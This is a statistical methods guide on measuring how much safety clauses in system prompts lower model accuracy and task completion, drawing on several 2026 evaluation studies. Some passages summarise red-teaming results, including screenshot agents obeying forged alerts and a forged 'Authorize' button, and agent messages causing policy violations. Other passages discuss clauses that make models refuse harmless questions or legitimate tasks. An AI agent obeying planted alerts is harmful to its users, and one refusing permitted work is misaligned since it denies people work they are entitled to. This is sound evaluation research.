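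Irrelevant text can also bias answers in one direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that text unrelated to an image generally lowered accuracy and, in most settings, made models answer "yes" less often. The shift was usually larger when the prompt presented the text as possibly relevant. A placebo should therefore be presented in the same way as the clause. If the clause is a bullet in the system prompt, the placebo should be one too, rather than a stray remark at the end of the question.

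When agents exchange messages, neutral text can account for a noticeable part of an effect. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) measures how often messages between agents lead to policy violations. With four agents, violations occurred in 1.0% of test blocks when the messages were hidden, 5.0% when neutral text in the same format replaced them, and 21.4% with the real messages. About 4 percentage points of the 20-point increase therefore came from simply receiving a message.

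### Neutral records and a safety checklist

The most useful example for safety clauses is the prompt experiment in DEPUTYBENCH, the set of simulated office tasks. Zhao and Lin added different material to the prompt and ran three models on 29 tasks. "Facts" below are company records, copied into the prompt, that show whether the requester has permission. "Neutral records" are administrative records of similar length that have no bearing on permission. The experiment also used two checklists, a general one and one that named the checks each task required.

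| Added to the prompt | Legitimate tasks completed | Change from default, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | 86.8% | |
| Neutral records | 91.9% | +5.2 (+1.1 to +9.2) |
| Facts | 91.4% | +4.6 (−0.6 to +9.8) |
| General checklist | 81.6% | −5.2 (−10.9 to +0.6) |
| Task checklist | 81.0% | −5.8 (−12.1 to 0.0) |
| Facts and task checklist | 85.6% | −1.1 (−7.5 to +5.2) |

The neutral records raised agents' completion of legitimate work as much as the facts did, so the facts' gain disappears when the neutral records are the baseline. A comparison with the default alone would suggest that the facts help, plausibly because agents no longer have to look them up. Of the five changes in the table, only the one for neutral records stayed significant after Zhao and Lin corrected for multiple comparisons.

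The neutral records, which served as the placebo, accounted for the gain in completion but not the gain in safety. The facts made agents safer by 8.1 points, while the neutral records changed safety by −0.6. The direct difference between the two arms was 8.6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.9.

The clearest evidence that a clause lowers completion comes from adding the task checklist to a prompt that already contained the facts. Completion fell by 5.8 points (−10.3 to −1.1), while safety rose by only 0.6 points (−1.1 to +2.3). Both arms contained a long block of added text, so the presence of such a block can't explain the drop. Safety had little room to improve because it was already 97.1% with the facts alone. The general checklist did make agents safer when the prompt lacked the facts, so this result doesn't justify removing a checklist from such a prompt.

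Even this comparison is incomplete, because Zhao and Lin had no placebo for the checklist itself. The task checklist added about 80 tokens, while their token counts imply that the facts added about 440, so the neutral records were several times too long to serve as its placebo. When a placebo can move the score as far as the clause does, a raw drop of 5.8 points is compatible with very different effects of the safety content. If a neutral 80-token list also lowered completion by 5 points, the safety content would account for almost none of the drop, whereas if the list raised completion by 5 points, as the neutral records did, the content would have lowered it by about 11.

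The 174 runs behind each percentage come from only 29 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so Zhao and Lin calculated their intervals by task. The neutral records matched the facts only approximately. For Seed 2.1 Turbo, they were 88% as long and had a somewhat different format. The default runs also came from an earlier experiment, so anything that changed in between could have affected the comparison.

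### Null edits

A null edit is a change to the prompt so small that nobody expects it to affect the results, such as replacing "when" with "if". The difference it produces shows the developer how much results can vary in her setup without a real effect. Running the identical prompt again is the strictest version, but it captures only run noise and any drift in the model or the test system.

Zhao and Lin's data include an unintended example of scores changing while the prompt stayed the same. The gain from neutral records was only 3.5 points when compared with two rounds of default runs, and its interval included zero. That implies the default prompt completed about 90.2% of the tasks in the second round, 3.4 points more than in the first. A gap of 5 points is less impressive given that much variation.

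The researchers also ran a planned test of irrelevant changes, with six models and 28 tasks. They changed names, identification numbers, the order of records and other details that didn't affect permission. They measured paired success, which requires an agent to finish the legitimate version of a task and hold back in the other version. They decided in advance to treat the changes as harmless if the 90% interval for the change in paired success lay entirely within 5 points of zero.

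| Model | Change in paired success, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Luna | −5.4 | −13.7 to +2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5.4 | −10.1 to −1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | +4.2 | −1.2 to +10.1 |
| Gemini 4 | +0.6 | −3.0 to +4.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.0 to +6.0 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | −1.2 | −8.3 to +6.0 |
| **Average** | **−1.0** | **−3.3 to +1.3** |

The average across models passed, but only Gemini 4 passed individually. Gains for some models offset losses for others, and each model's interval is wide. Gemini 3.8 Flash's interval excludes zero, but that is weak evidence of a real loss. Even if the rewrites had no effect, at least one of six independent 90% intervals would exclude zero about 47% of the time.

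So the developer can't assume that her model ignores irrelevant changes just because models do on average. The test also changed only the records, not the instructions. Zhao and Lin did reword the system prompt, among other changes, in a separate check with three models and 24 tasks. They found no significant differences, but most of the results were too imprecise to show that any difference was within the 5-point margin.

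### Moving the clause

The effect of an instruction's position varies by model, and the same move can help one model and hurt another. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares the share of rules that models follow when the same block of rules is in the system prompt and when it is in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message raised that share by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), moving a one-line instruction from before competition mathematics problems to after them changed scores by less than 2 points.

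"Position" can mean where a paragraph falls in the text or which message contains it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the two by putting the same paragraph at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. The first two placements are in different messages but both come before the question, while the last two are in the same message on opposite sides of the question.

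*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) shows how an instruction's position can distort a benchmark. The researchers measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The wording of the two instructions also differed slightly, so these changes may not be due to position alone. In a second test, they moved a sentence without changing its wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave in 5.1 points less often, while Qwen3-4B showed no meaningful change.

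If moving the safety clause changes the developer's score, she should check whether moving the placebo changes it in the same way. If it does, the change comes from the position rather than the safety content.

A placebo in plain prose would also be a poor match for a clause in a structured block, because format can change a model's score. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 91.3% when the system prompt gave a set of definitions in prose and 78.8% when it gave the same definitions as a block of JSON.

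### Two controls that fall short

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MMA-SafetyBench*, tested whether agents that work from screenshots obey forged alerts. Some of their standard prompts encouraged agents to obey, such as the one for desktop tasks, which included the instruction to "trust on-screen prompts as necessary system steps". Their "neutral" prompts removed such lines but also added a warning not to treat pop-ups and notices as higher-priority instructions. The average attack success rate fell from 55.2% to 50.6% with the neutral prompts, but this comparison can't show whether removing the lines or adding the warning caused the drop. For web tasks, the printed standard and neutral templates also specify different formats for the agent's action.

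Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the "neutral" prompt both removes the old lines and adds a warning. Two more arms, each making only one of these changes, would separate their effects. The warning is itself a safety clause, so this prompt couldn't serve as the no-clause arm in a cost study.

*Mind the GAP*, the study of forbidden tool use, has no neutral text to match the length of its 48-word safety condition. A third condition adds 40 words urging the model to use its tools. That text is about the right length for a placebo, but it pushes the model's behavior in the opposite direction from the safety text.

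The results for DeepSeek V3.2 show why a neutral suffix would have helped. The model avoided forbidden calls in 21% of runs with no suffix, 38% with the safety suffix and 50% with the suffix urging tool use. *Mind the GAP* traces most of the increase under the tool-use suffix to the model using tools less, as the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%. Without this third condition, a reader would credit the safety suffix's entire 17-point gain to its content, but the result makes an unexpected reaction to any added suffix another possible explanation. The other five models behaved as expected, so this may be specific to DeepSeek, but only a neutral suffix of the same length could show whether the safety suffix's content caused the gain.

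A neutral placebo can't test whether merely raising the subject of safety affects the model. Usama and Chang found that restrictive prompts and permissive ones ("you have no restrictions") changed a model's internal activity in nearly the same pattern across layers. Adding a control prompt that mentions physical harm without asking the model to decline anything would test whether the topic alone lowers scores.

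### Recording why a task failed

Accuracy lumps together failures that call for different repairs. The developer should give every failed task one of these labels:

- **Timeout:** the run reached a limit on time, length or number of steps.
- **Refusal:** the model declined the task or a necessary part of it.
- **Unreadable format:** the model attempted an answer, but the marking program couldn't extract it.
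- **Wrong answer:** the program could read the answer, and it was incorrect.

The researcher should check for refusals and runs that stopped halfway before checking the format. Both usually lack the expected answer tag, so a program that checks the format first will label them as formatting failures. Someone who can't see which arm an answer came from should check a sample of the labels.

In the invented example, the labels might look like this:

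| | Right | Wrong | Refusal | Unreadable | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the clause** | 84 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **With the clause** | 81 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The clause lowered the score by 3 points. Unreadable answers rose by four, wrong answers fell by one, and refusals didn't change. If more lenient marking finds the right letter in the unreadable answers, the developer can fix the format instruction and keep the safety clause.

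Dropping the unreadable answers makes the clause seem to help slightly, because the two arms no longer cover the same questions. Among the answers the program could mark, accuracy is 87.5% without the clause (84 of 96) and 88.0% with it (81 of 92). She should keep all 100 questions in the denominator for every arm.

Agent runs need at least one more label, for when the agent stops to ask for confirmation. Zhao and Lin's main DEPUTYBENCH results exclude legitimate runs where the agent asked for verification and the simulation had no reply ready. Counting those runs as failures would lower a model's paired success by 0.2 to 7.7 points. A safety clause may well make an agent ask more often, so excluding such runs could understate how much the clause reduces success.

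In a separate study of reminders to check permission, a labeling model classified 138 legitimate tasks that agents had failed to finish. It labeled 59 as refusals, 31 as execution errors and 48 as other endings, and a second model gave similar totals. Counting only refusals would have missed more than half of the failures.

Mislabeling can also make an agent look safer than it is. In one of Wang and colleagues' desktop tests, the model decided to click a forged "Authorize" button but missed it. A score based on clicks alone counts that as resisting the attack. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, the attacks hit their exact target 42.6% of the time, and either hit it or disrupted the task 79.0% of the time.

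Rare failures are easy to miss if the developer runs each question once with the model set to give its most likely reply. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model which gives in on 20% of its attempts will then appear never to give in, so they sampled 20 replies per question. Refusals of harmless questions are usually rare too. If a clause raises the chance of refusal from 1% to 10% on some questions, the most likely reply to each may still be an ordinary answer, and the developer will measure no increase in refusals.

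## How many questions, runs and wordings a study needs

The developer measured a clause cost, *D*, of 3 points on 100 questions. The likely gap between *D* and the true cost depends on how many questions she asks, how many times she runs each one, and how many wordings she tries. Increasing each number reduces a different part of the noise.

### The noise in a comparison of two prompts

Each question again adds +1, −1 or 0 to the comparison, with +1 when only the prompt without the clause is right. *D* is the average of these values. Their squares average *q*, the disagreement rate, and a variance is the average square minus the squared average. The variance per question, *v*, and the standard error of *D* over *n* questions are therefore

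*v* = *q* − *D*² and SE = √(*v*/*n*).

In the example, *v* is 0.13 − 0.0009 = 0.129, and the standard error is 3.6 points. The 95% interval for the clause cost runs from about −4 to +10 points.

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for this design, formalizes the earlier comparison with 13 coin tosses. If the prompts are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The chance of 8 or more heads in 13 tosses is 2,380/8,192, or 0.29. Doubling it to cover both directions gives a *p*-value of 0.58. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2, a gap of at least 9 points.

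This is the exact form of the test. Other forms use a normal approximation or count the observed split at half weight (the "mid-p" form). In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated five such tests on 500 questions. The tests' false-positive rates were all within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. Where theory predicted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the median detection rate was 76% for the exact test and 79% for the mid-p form. The choice of form rarely matters except when the *p*-value is close to 0.05. In one comparison of two models on 10,042 questions, the approximate test gave *p* = 0.049 and the exact test gave *p* = 0.054.

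When disagreements are very rare, the normal approximation fails and the exact test should replace it. Five disagreements that all go against the clause give *p* = 0.06, so no study with fewer than six disagreements can reach significance. If there are no disagreements, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Even with no losses in 100 questions, the clause's true loss rate could be as high as about 3%.

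### Questions needed for 80% power

A study's power is its chance of finding a true difference of a given size statistically significant. A result is significant when *D* is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true cost is exactly that large, half of all studies will miss it. For 80% power, the true cost has to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), and this is the minimum detectable effect. Solving for the number of questions gives

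*n* = 7.85 × (*q* − *D*²)/*D*²,

where *D* is now the true cost that the developer wants to be able to detect.

With 100 questions and a disagreement rate of 13%, the minimum detectable effect is about 10 points. If the clause really lowers accuracy by 3 points, her study had only about a 13% chance of detecting it. The table gives the number of questions she would need. The last row is for separate samples of questions, assuming 81% accuracy with the clause.

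| Design | To detect 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, *q* = 5% | 430 | 970 | 3,900 |
| Paired, *q* = 13% | 1,100 | 2,500 | 10,200 |
| Paired, *q* = 25% | 2,200 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| Unpaired (per prompt) | 2,500 | 5,800 | 23,700 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of questions needed. Pairing reduces that number by a little over half in her case, which is typical. Kotawala compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. In that data, none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the 80% standard, while every gap above 5 points did.

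Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Some give the number of questions for each arm of an unpaired study, and a user may then multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two prompts' results. This gives half the right answer with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

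The developer should calculate the study's size from the smallest drop in score that would change her decision, not from the 3-point drop she observed. An observed drop is too noisy to plan from, and one that chance made larger than the true drop would make the next study too small.

### When to repeat runs

Part of the disagreement between two prompts is run noise, which would appear even if the prompts were identical. Wang measured both run noise and question noise for many pairs of models. If each prompt answers every question *K* times and the developer averages the results, then

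*v* = question part + run part/*K*.

The table extends Wang's HumanEval example. Its last column gives the minimum detectable effects at 80% power, which are about 1.4 times the thresholds for significance.

| Analysis | Gap needed for *p* < 0.05 | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | about 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired | 8 points | about 11 points |
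| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points | 3 to 6 points |

In most of Wang's data, run noise was larger than question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, it was about a sixth as large in one comparison of two models during training.

Wang also found that the total variance *v* for two models of similar accuracy *p* is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), so researchers can estimate *v* before collecting pilot data. The theory behind this rule predicts that two runs of the same prompt will disagree on a share of questions that is also about *p*(1 − *p*), or 15% for an accuracy of 81%. Run noise could therefore produce the developer's 13% disagreement even if the clause had no effect. The rule fits less well when the model is close to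 guessing on multiple-choice questions, and run noise can be much smaller when the model's answers are nearly deterministic.

Suppose run noise accounts for 0.08 of her 0.13. Averaging five runs of each prompt on her 100 questions lowers the minimum detectable effect from 10 points to about 7. More runs barely help, because question noise alone keeps the minimum above 6. If she uses the same number of calls on 500 different questions, each run once, she can detect 4.5 points. Repeats reduce only run noise, while new questions reduce question noise too, so repeats are worthwhile mainly when she has run out of questions or new ones are hard to write.

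However, if she cares only about these 100 questions, as with a fixed list of tasks her product has to complete, question noise is irrelevant and she needs only repeated runs.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. On the code benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but it came mostly from variation between runs at 0.8 and mostly from variation between questions at 0.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* explains why with a true-or-false test where the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half, and always incorrectly otherwise. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, which averaging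 over more runs cannot reduce.

### Adding wordings

All of this concerns two exact prompts. To learn whether the content of the clause lowers accuracy, the developer needs several wordings in each arm, for example *m* phrasings of the safety clause and *m* placebos. If every version answers the same *n* questions once, the variance of the measured cost is approximately

Var(*D*) = 2τ²/*m* + *v*/(*nm*).

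The first term comes from the choice of wordings, which gives the average of each of the two arms a variance of τ²/*m*. This term doesn't contain *n*, so adding questions doesn't reduce it.

The developer's earlier estimate of τ was 1.3 points, with a wide margin of error. If we assume 1.5 to be cautious, the standard error with one wording per arm can't fall below √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, even with unlimited questions. The study would then have 80% power only for effects of about 6 points or more.

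| Wordings per arm | Detectable with 500 questions | With unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 8 | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 16 | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The last row takes 16,000 calls to the model. If she used the same number of calls to ask 8,000 questions with one wording per arm, she could not detect a difference smaller than about 6 points.

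The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The versions in each arm are independent examples of how someone might write that text, and τ is the same in both arms.
- She already knows τ. A study with one wording per arm can't estimate it.
- The questions are unrelated to one another.
- Apart from its average cost, the clause affects all questions alike, whatever the wording.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for a safety clause. A clause about physical harm may make the model refuse the same few chemistry questions under every wording. These losses depend on which questions are in the benchmark, so adding more wordings doesn't average them out. They add a shared question-by-clause term, *s*²/*n*, to the variance, and the last term of the formula becomes (*v* − *s*²)/(*nm*).

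The simple case sets *s*² to zero. If the clause turned correct answers into wrong ones on the same 3% of questions under every wording, *s*² would be about 0.03. With 16 wordings and 500 questions, this would raise the minimum detectable effect from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

Assuming that wordings are independent can also overstate the noise. Suppose a researcher writes *m* versions of the rest of the prompt and tests each one with and without the clause. A version that does well without the clause will probably do well with it too, so much of the wording noise cancels when the two scores are subtracted, leaving less than 2τ²/*m*. This design is efficient for testing whether the cost holds across different prompts, but it can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its wording, because every version phrases the clause the same way.

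### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists made the equivalent mistake with words. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs and times 200 readers on ten nouns and ten verbs. Some words take longer to read for reasons unrelated to whether they are nouns or verbs, so the two sets will differ a little even if nouns and verbs in general do not. With enough readers, that accidental difference becomes statistically significant. The researcher then concludes that people read nouns faster than verbs, but the test only shows that they read these ten nouns faster than these ten verbs.

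*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) credits Clark with first describing this error, in 1973, as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect applies to the particular items in a study, whereas a random effect treats those items as a sample from a larger population. Judd, Westfall and Kenny repeated the argument in 2012 for psychology experiments that use a sample of stimuli, such as faces or sentences. The remedy in each case is to model both people and items as random factors.

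In a clause study, the questions correspond to the readers and the wordings to the words. Suppose the clause's content has no effect, τ is 1.5 points, the disagreement rate is 13% and each arm has one wording. A paired test that treats the wordings as fixed will be significant in about 9% of studies with 100 questions, 37% with 1,100 and 74% with 10,000. The test is valid for comparing the two exact prompts, but it becomes worse evidence about the clause's content as the number of questions grows.

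Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in 4,676 contests between chatbots, which judge models scored using five prompts. With 100 contests, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts about 95% of the time. With 2,000 contests, they contained it only 78% of the time.

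A published result can weaken when researchers account for dependence between items. One study made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers, and found lower accuracy on the variants across 25 models. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, allowing the original problems to differ in difficulty and resampling each problem's variants together as a family. The change in accuracy was significant for only 8 models, because 5,000 variants of 100 problems provide much less information than 5,000 separate problems. The other 12 may still have been affected, since 100 families are too few to rule out a modest drop. For five of the eight, the effect was not significant under any of four alternative prompts.

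### How much variance comes from prompts

Several studies from 2026 treat prompts as a random factor and estimate how much of the variance they cause.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate lessons from classroom transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. Messing analyzed 200 MMLU questions with four prompts and three models.

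| Study and measure | Share of variance from prompts |
|---|---|
| Messing: accuracy on MMLU | 2.7% |
| Haase and colleagues: originality of ideas | 36.4% |
| Haase and colleagues: number of ideas | 4.2% |
| Hardy and Kim: error in predicting learning | 15%, together with the choice of model |

The 36.4% reflects more than wording noise, because half of the prompts Haase and colleagues used added a strategy, such as a creative persona or a worked example. Only four were minor variations on the basic prompt. By contrast, prompts hardly changed the number of ideas, while repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 33.7% of the variance in that number.

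Wording still matters, even though Messing's figure, the most relevant one for accuracy, is only 2.7%. That figure is a share of the variance of an average score, and most of that variance comes from the difficulty of the questions. A paired comparison on one model cancels out that difficulty. The question and model terms together make up about 97% of Messing's total, so the prompt terms are nearly all that a paired comparison would leave. Accuracy under the four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

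Messing excluded a fifth prompt that was mistakenly written without a request for a letter as the answer. As a result, many replies were cut off before giving one. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

A study of system-prompt clauses needs a crossed statistical model, with questions and wordings as separate random factors, because each wording applies to every question and can raise or lower all the scores together. Romanou and colleagues treat rewordings as nested within questions, since each question in Brittlebench has its own altered versions.

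*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends random-effects models for benchmark results in general. Messing notes that the report separates accuracy on the benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions. Similarly, the exact-prompt question covers only the wordings tested, while the content question covers the wider population of wordings.

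### Few wordings and related questions

A developer can approximate the result of a crossed model by treating each version's accuracy as a single observation and comparing the two groups of *m* accuracies with an ordinary two-sample *t*-test. The scatter within each group already includes both τ and the noise in each version's score, so she doesn't have to estimate τ separately.

This leaves out the shared question-by-clause term. To include it, she averages each question's results over the wordings in each arm, subtracts one arm's average from the other's, and calculates the standard error of these differences across questions. Adding the square of that standard error to the squared standard error from the *t*-test slightly overestimates the total variance, because both include the leftover noise.

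The multiplier of 1.96 is too small when there are few wordings, because the scatter itself is uncertain. With 16 wordings per arm it should be 2.04, which hardly changes the result. With three per arm, as in her matched set of safety phrasings and placebos, it should be 2.78. That set can detect only differences of about 9 points or more with 100 questions, and about 5 or more with 1,000.

Related questions also make a study less informative than its size suggests. If ten questions concern the same passage, or all involve chemistry, the clause may help or hurt them together. The required number of questions grows by the design effect,

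1 + (average group size − 1) × ICC,

where the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how similar the with-and-without differences are inside a group. With groups of ten and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, and the 1,100 questions become about 1,600.

The correction is sometimes much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error of a single score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. For paired differences, Kotawala used the 14 subjects in the benchmark MMLU-Pro as groups. The median design effect was 1.9, but for one pair of models it was 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621. In that pair, a few subjects produced most of the gap. The effect of a safety clause may well be concentrated in the same way, because such clauses name particular subjects.

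A study with grouped questions should resample or average whole groups, as Zhao and Lin did with their office tasks. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) adds that the usual group-based standard errors are unreliable with few groups, and recommends versions that correct the bias.

### Testing several clauses

The developer's prompt has ten clauses. If none of them has any effect and she tests each at the 5% level with independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A false alarm could easily lead her to delete a harmless clause.

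The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so in a study of ten clauses, each has to reach *p* < 0.005. For 80% power to detect a 3-point drop, the study would then need about 1,900 questions instead of 1,100. A study of three clauses would need about 1,500. The number of questions grows slowly because the test statistic needed for significance rises slowly as tests are added. Kotawala calculates that even 40 comparisons multiply the number of questions by only 2.1.

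Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. The researcher sorts the ten *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Długosz and colleagues chose this method to avoid dismissing real but marginal effects. When a few false alarms are acceptable, as in a screening study before a second test, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of flagged clauses that are false alarms.

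A study can still have enough power after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for hidden biases in models' decisions, tested between 30 and 190 concepts per model using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. With 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in the final stage, it detected 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points.

The researcher has to complete the list of tests before she sees any scores. None of these methods covers a search that keeps generating new edits based on earlier results on the same questions.

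### Showing that a cost is small

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a clause is harmless. The developer's interval of −4 to +10 points is compatible with both no drop in performance and a serious one. To support the claim that the clause doesn't meaningfully reduce performance, she needs an equivalence test.

She starts by choosing a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for her product. She then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the clause hurts performance by more than the margin and one to rule out that it helps by more than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin, the rule that Zhao and Lin used for irrelevant changes to office records. Her 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +8.9, so she can't claim equivalence within 5 points. With 100 questions and 13% disagreement, she couldn't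 claim it even if *D* were exactly zero, because the interval would still extend 5.9 points to either side.

If the true difference is zero, a paired study of two exact prompts needs about 8.6 × *q*/margin² questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, where *q* is the share of questions whose outcome differs between the prompts. At *q* = 13%, that is 450 questions for a margin of 5 points, 1,200 for 3 and 2,800 for 2. If the safety instruction lowers the score by 1 point and the margin is 3, only 2 points of the margin remain, and the study needs about 2,000 questions. Showing only that the drop is below 3 points, without ruling out an improvement, takes just one of the two equivalence tests and about 900 questions if the true difference is zero.

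*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Shih-Yao Lin, 2026) gives an example from another field. Models that answer questions about long videos see only a few frames, and many papers claim gains from choosing those frames cleverly. Lin compared several ways of choosing eight frames with even spacing on 900 questions. The largest gain was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +5.0. None of the gains was significant, and all the methods were equivalent to even spacing within 5 points. The true gain could still be 3 or 4 points, so a developer worried that a safety instruction lowers scores by 3 points would need a margin smaller than 5.

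Lin also reports that with 200 questions, a size common in that field, the minimum detectable effect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 of the 900 questions at random, 35.8% of the draws showed an effect in the opposite direction to the one found on the full set.

Wording noise also limits equivalence claims. With τ at 1.5 points and one wording per arm, the 90% interval extends at least 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so a study cannot show that the clause's content lowers the score by less than 3 points, however many questions it uses. With 16 wordings per arm and 500 questions, a clause with no effect has about an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points.

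### Dividing a budget

Messing recommends running a small pilot study to find where the variance comes from before running the full study. A pilot for a safety clause could follow these steps.

1. **Fix the aim.** Decide whether the claim concerns one exact prompt or the clause's content. Write down the smallest cost that matters, the list of clauses to test and, for an equivalence claim, the margin.
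2. **Run a pilot.** Test about five wordings per arm on a few hundred questions, and run each version twice.
3. **Calculate three disagreement rates.** Compare two runs of the same version, two versions from the same arm, and two versions from different arms.
4. **Estimate the parts of the noise.** The rate for repeated runs is the run part. The rate for different arms is *q*. Subtracting the rate for the same arm from *q* gives roughly *s*². The scores within each arm give τ, after the correction for sampling error.
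5. **Compare designs.** Put these values into the variance formula for every division of calls that the budget allows.
6. **Run the chosen design** on questions that the pilot didn't use, and don't add more because the result is close to significant.

Suppose the three rates are 8%, 10% and 13%. The run part is 0.08, *s*² is about 0.03, and the remaining 0.02 comes from wordings that suit some questions better than others. If τ is 1.5 points, the developer can compare ways to allocate 10,000 calls, with half on each arm.

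| Wordings per arm | Questions | Runs | Detectable cost of the clause's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 5.5 points |
| 25 | 200 | 1 | 3.8 points |

These figures use the multiplier of 2.80. Allowing for the small number of wordings raises the result to about 3.8 points for five wordings and 3.3 for ten.

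Repeating runs of the same wording is a poor use of the budget here, because each new wording of the clause also adds a new run. Messing found something similar on MMLU, where running each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on the pilot.

With one run per question, the best number of wordings is about τ × √(2*M*)/*s*, where *M* is the number of calls per arm and τ is expressed as a fraction (here 0.015). For *M* = 5,000, this gives about 9 wordings and 550 questions. The exact split between wordings and questions matters little, as the rows for 5 and 10 wordings show, so a rough pilot estimate of *s* is enough. If τ were 0.005, three wordings would do, although the researcher would want a few more to estimate the scatter between wordings.

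Detecting a 2-point drop caused by the safety instruction would take about 19 wordings, 1,300 questions and nearly 50,000 calls. If that is too expensive, she can compare only the two prompts she might ship. If their results disagree on 13% of questions, about 2,500 questions and 5,000 calls would detect a 2-point difference, but the finding would apply only to those two exact prompts.

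## Judging published measurements of safety-clause costs

Most papers that report the effect of a safety instruction give only a few totals. That is often enough to tell whether the effect is larger than the noise. A reader should look for eight things:

1. **Questions:** how many different ones each prompt answered.
2. **Runs:** how many times the model answered each question.
3. **Wordings:** how many versions of the safety text the researchers tried.
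4. **Placebo:** whether they compared the safety text with neutral text or with nothing.
5. **Pairing:** whether both prompts faced the same questions, and how many results changed in each direction.
6. **Outcome:** what counted as success, and what happened to refusals, format errors and unfinished answers.
7. **Reported difference:** its size, and whether it was the largest of several.
8. **Minimum detectable effect:** its size at 80% power.

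The reader can usually calculate the last item. If a paper gives only totals for two prompts tested on the same *n* questions, the reader can estimate the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), using Wang's rule that *v* is close to *p*(1 − *p*). The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times the standard error.

### A course experiment with 300 answers per prompt

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment, posted on the forum LessWrong, compared three safety prompts. One was a few sentences long, one listed eight principles and one had thirty lines of rules. The author tested all eight combinations of the three, including no safety prompt. Two 8-billion-parameter models answered 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the author repeated this three times with newly drawn questions.

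Each condition therefore has 300 answers. At 50% accuracy, where sampling noise is greatest, the standard error of an unpaired difference is √(2 × 0.25/300), or 4.1 points. An observed difference has to be about 8 points to be statistically significant, and the true difference has to be about 11 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If eight prompts had the same true accuracy, the best and worst would still score about 8 points apart on average.

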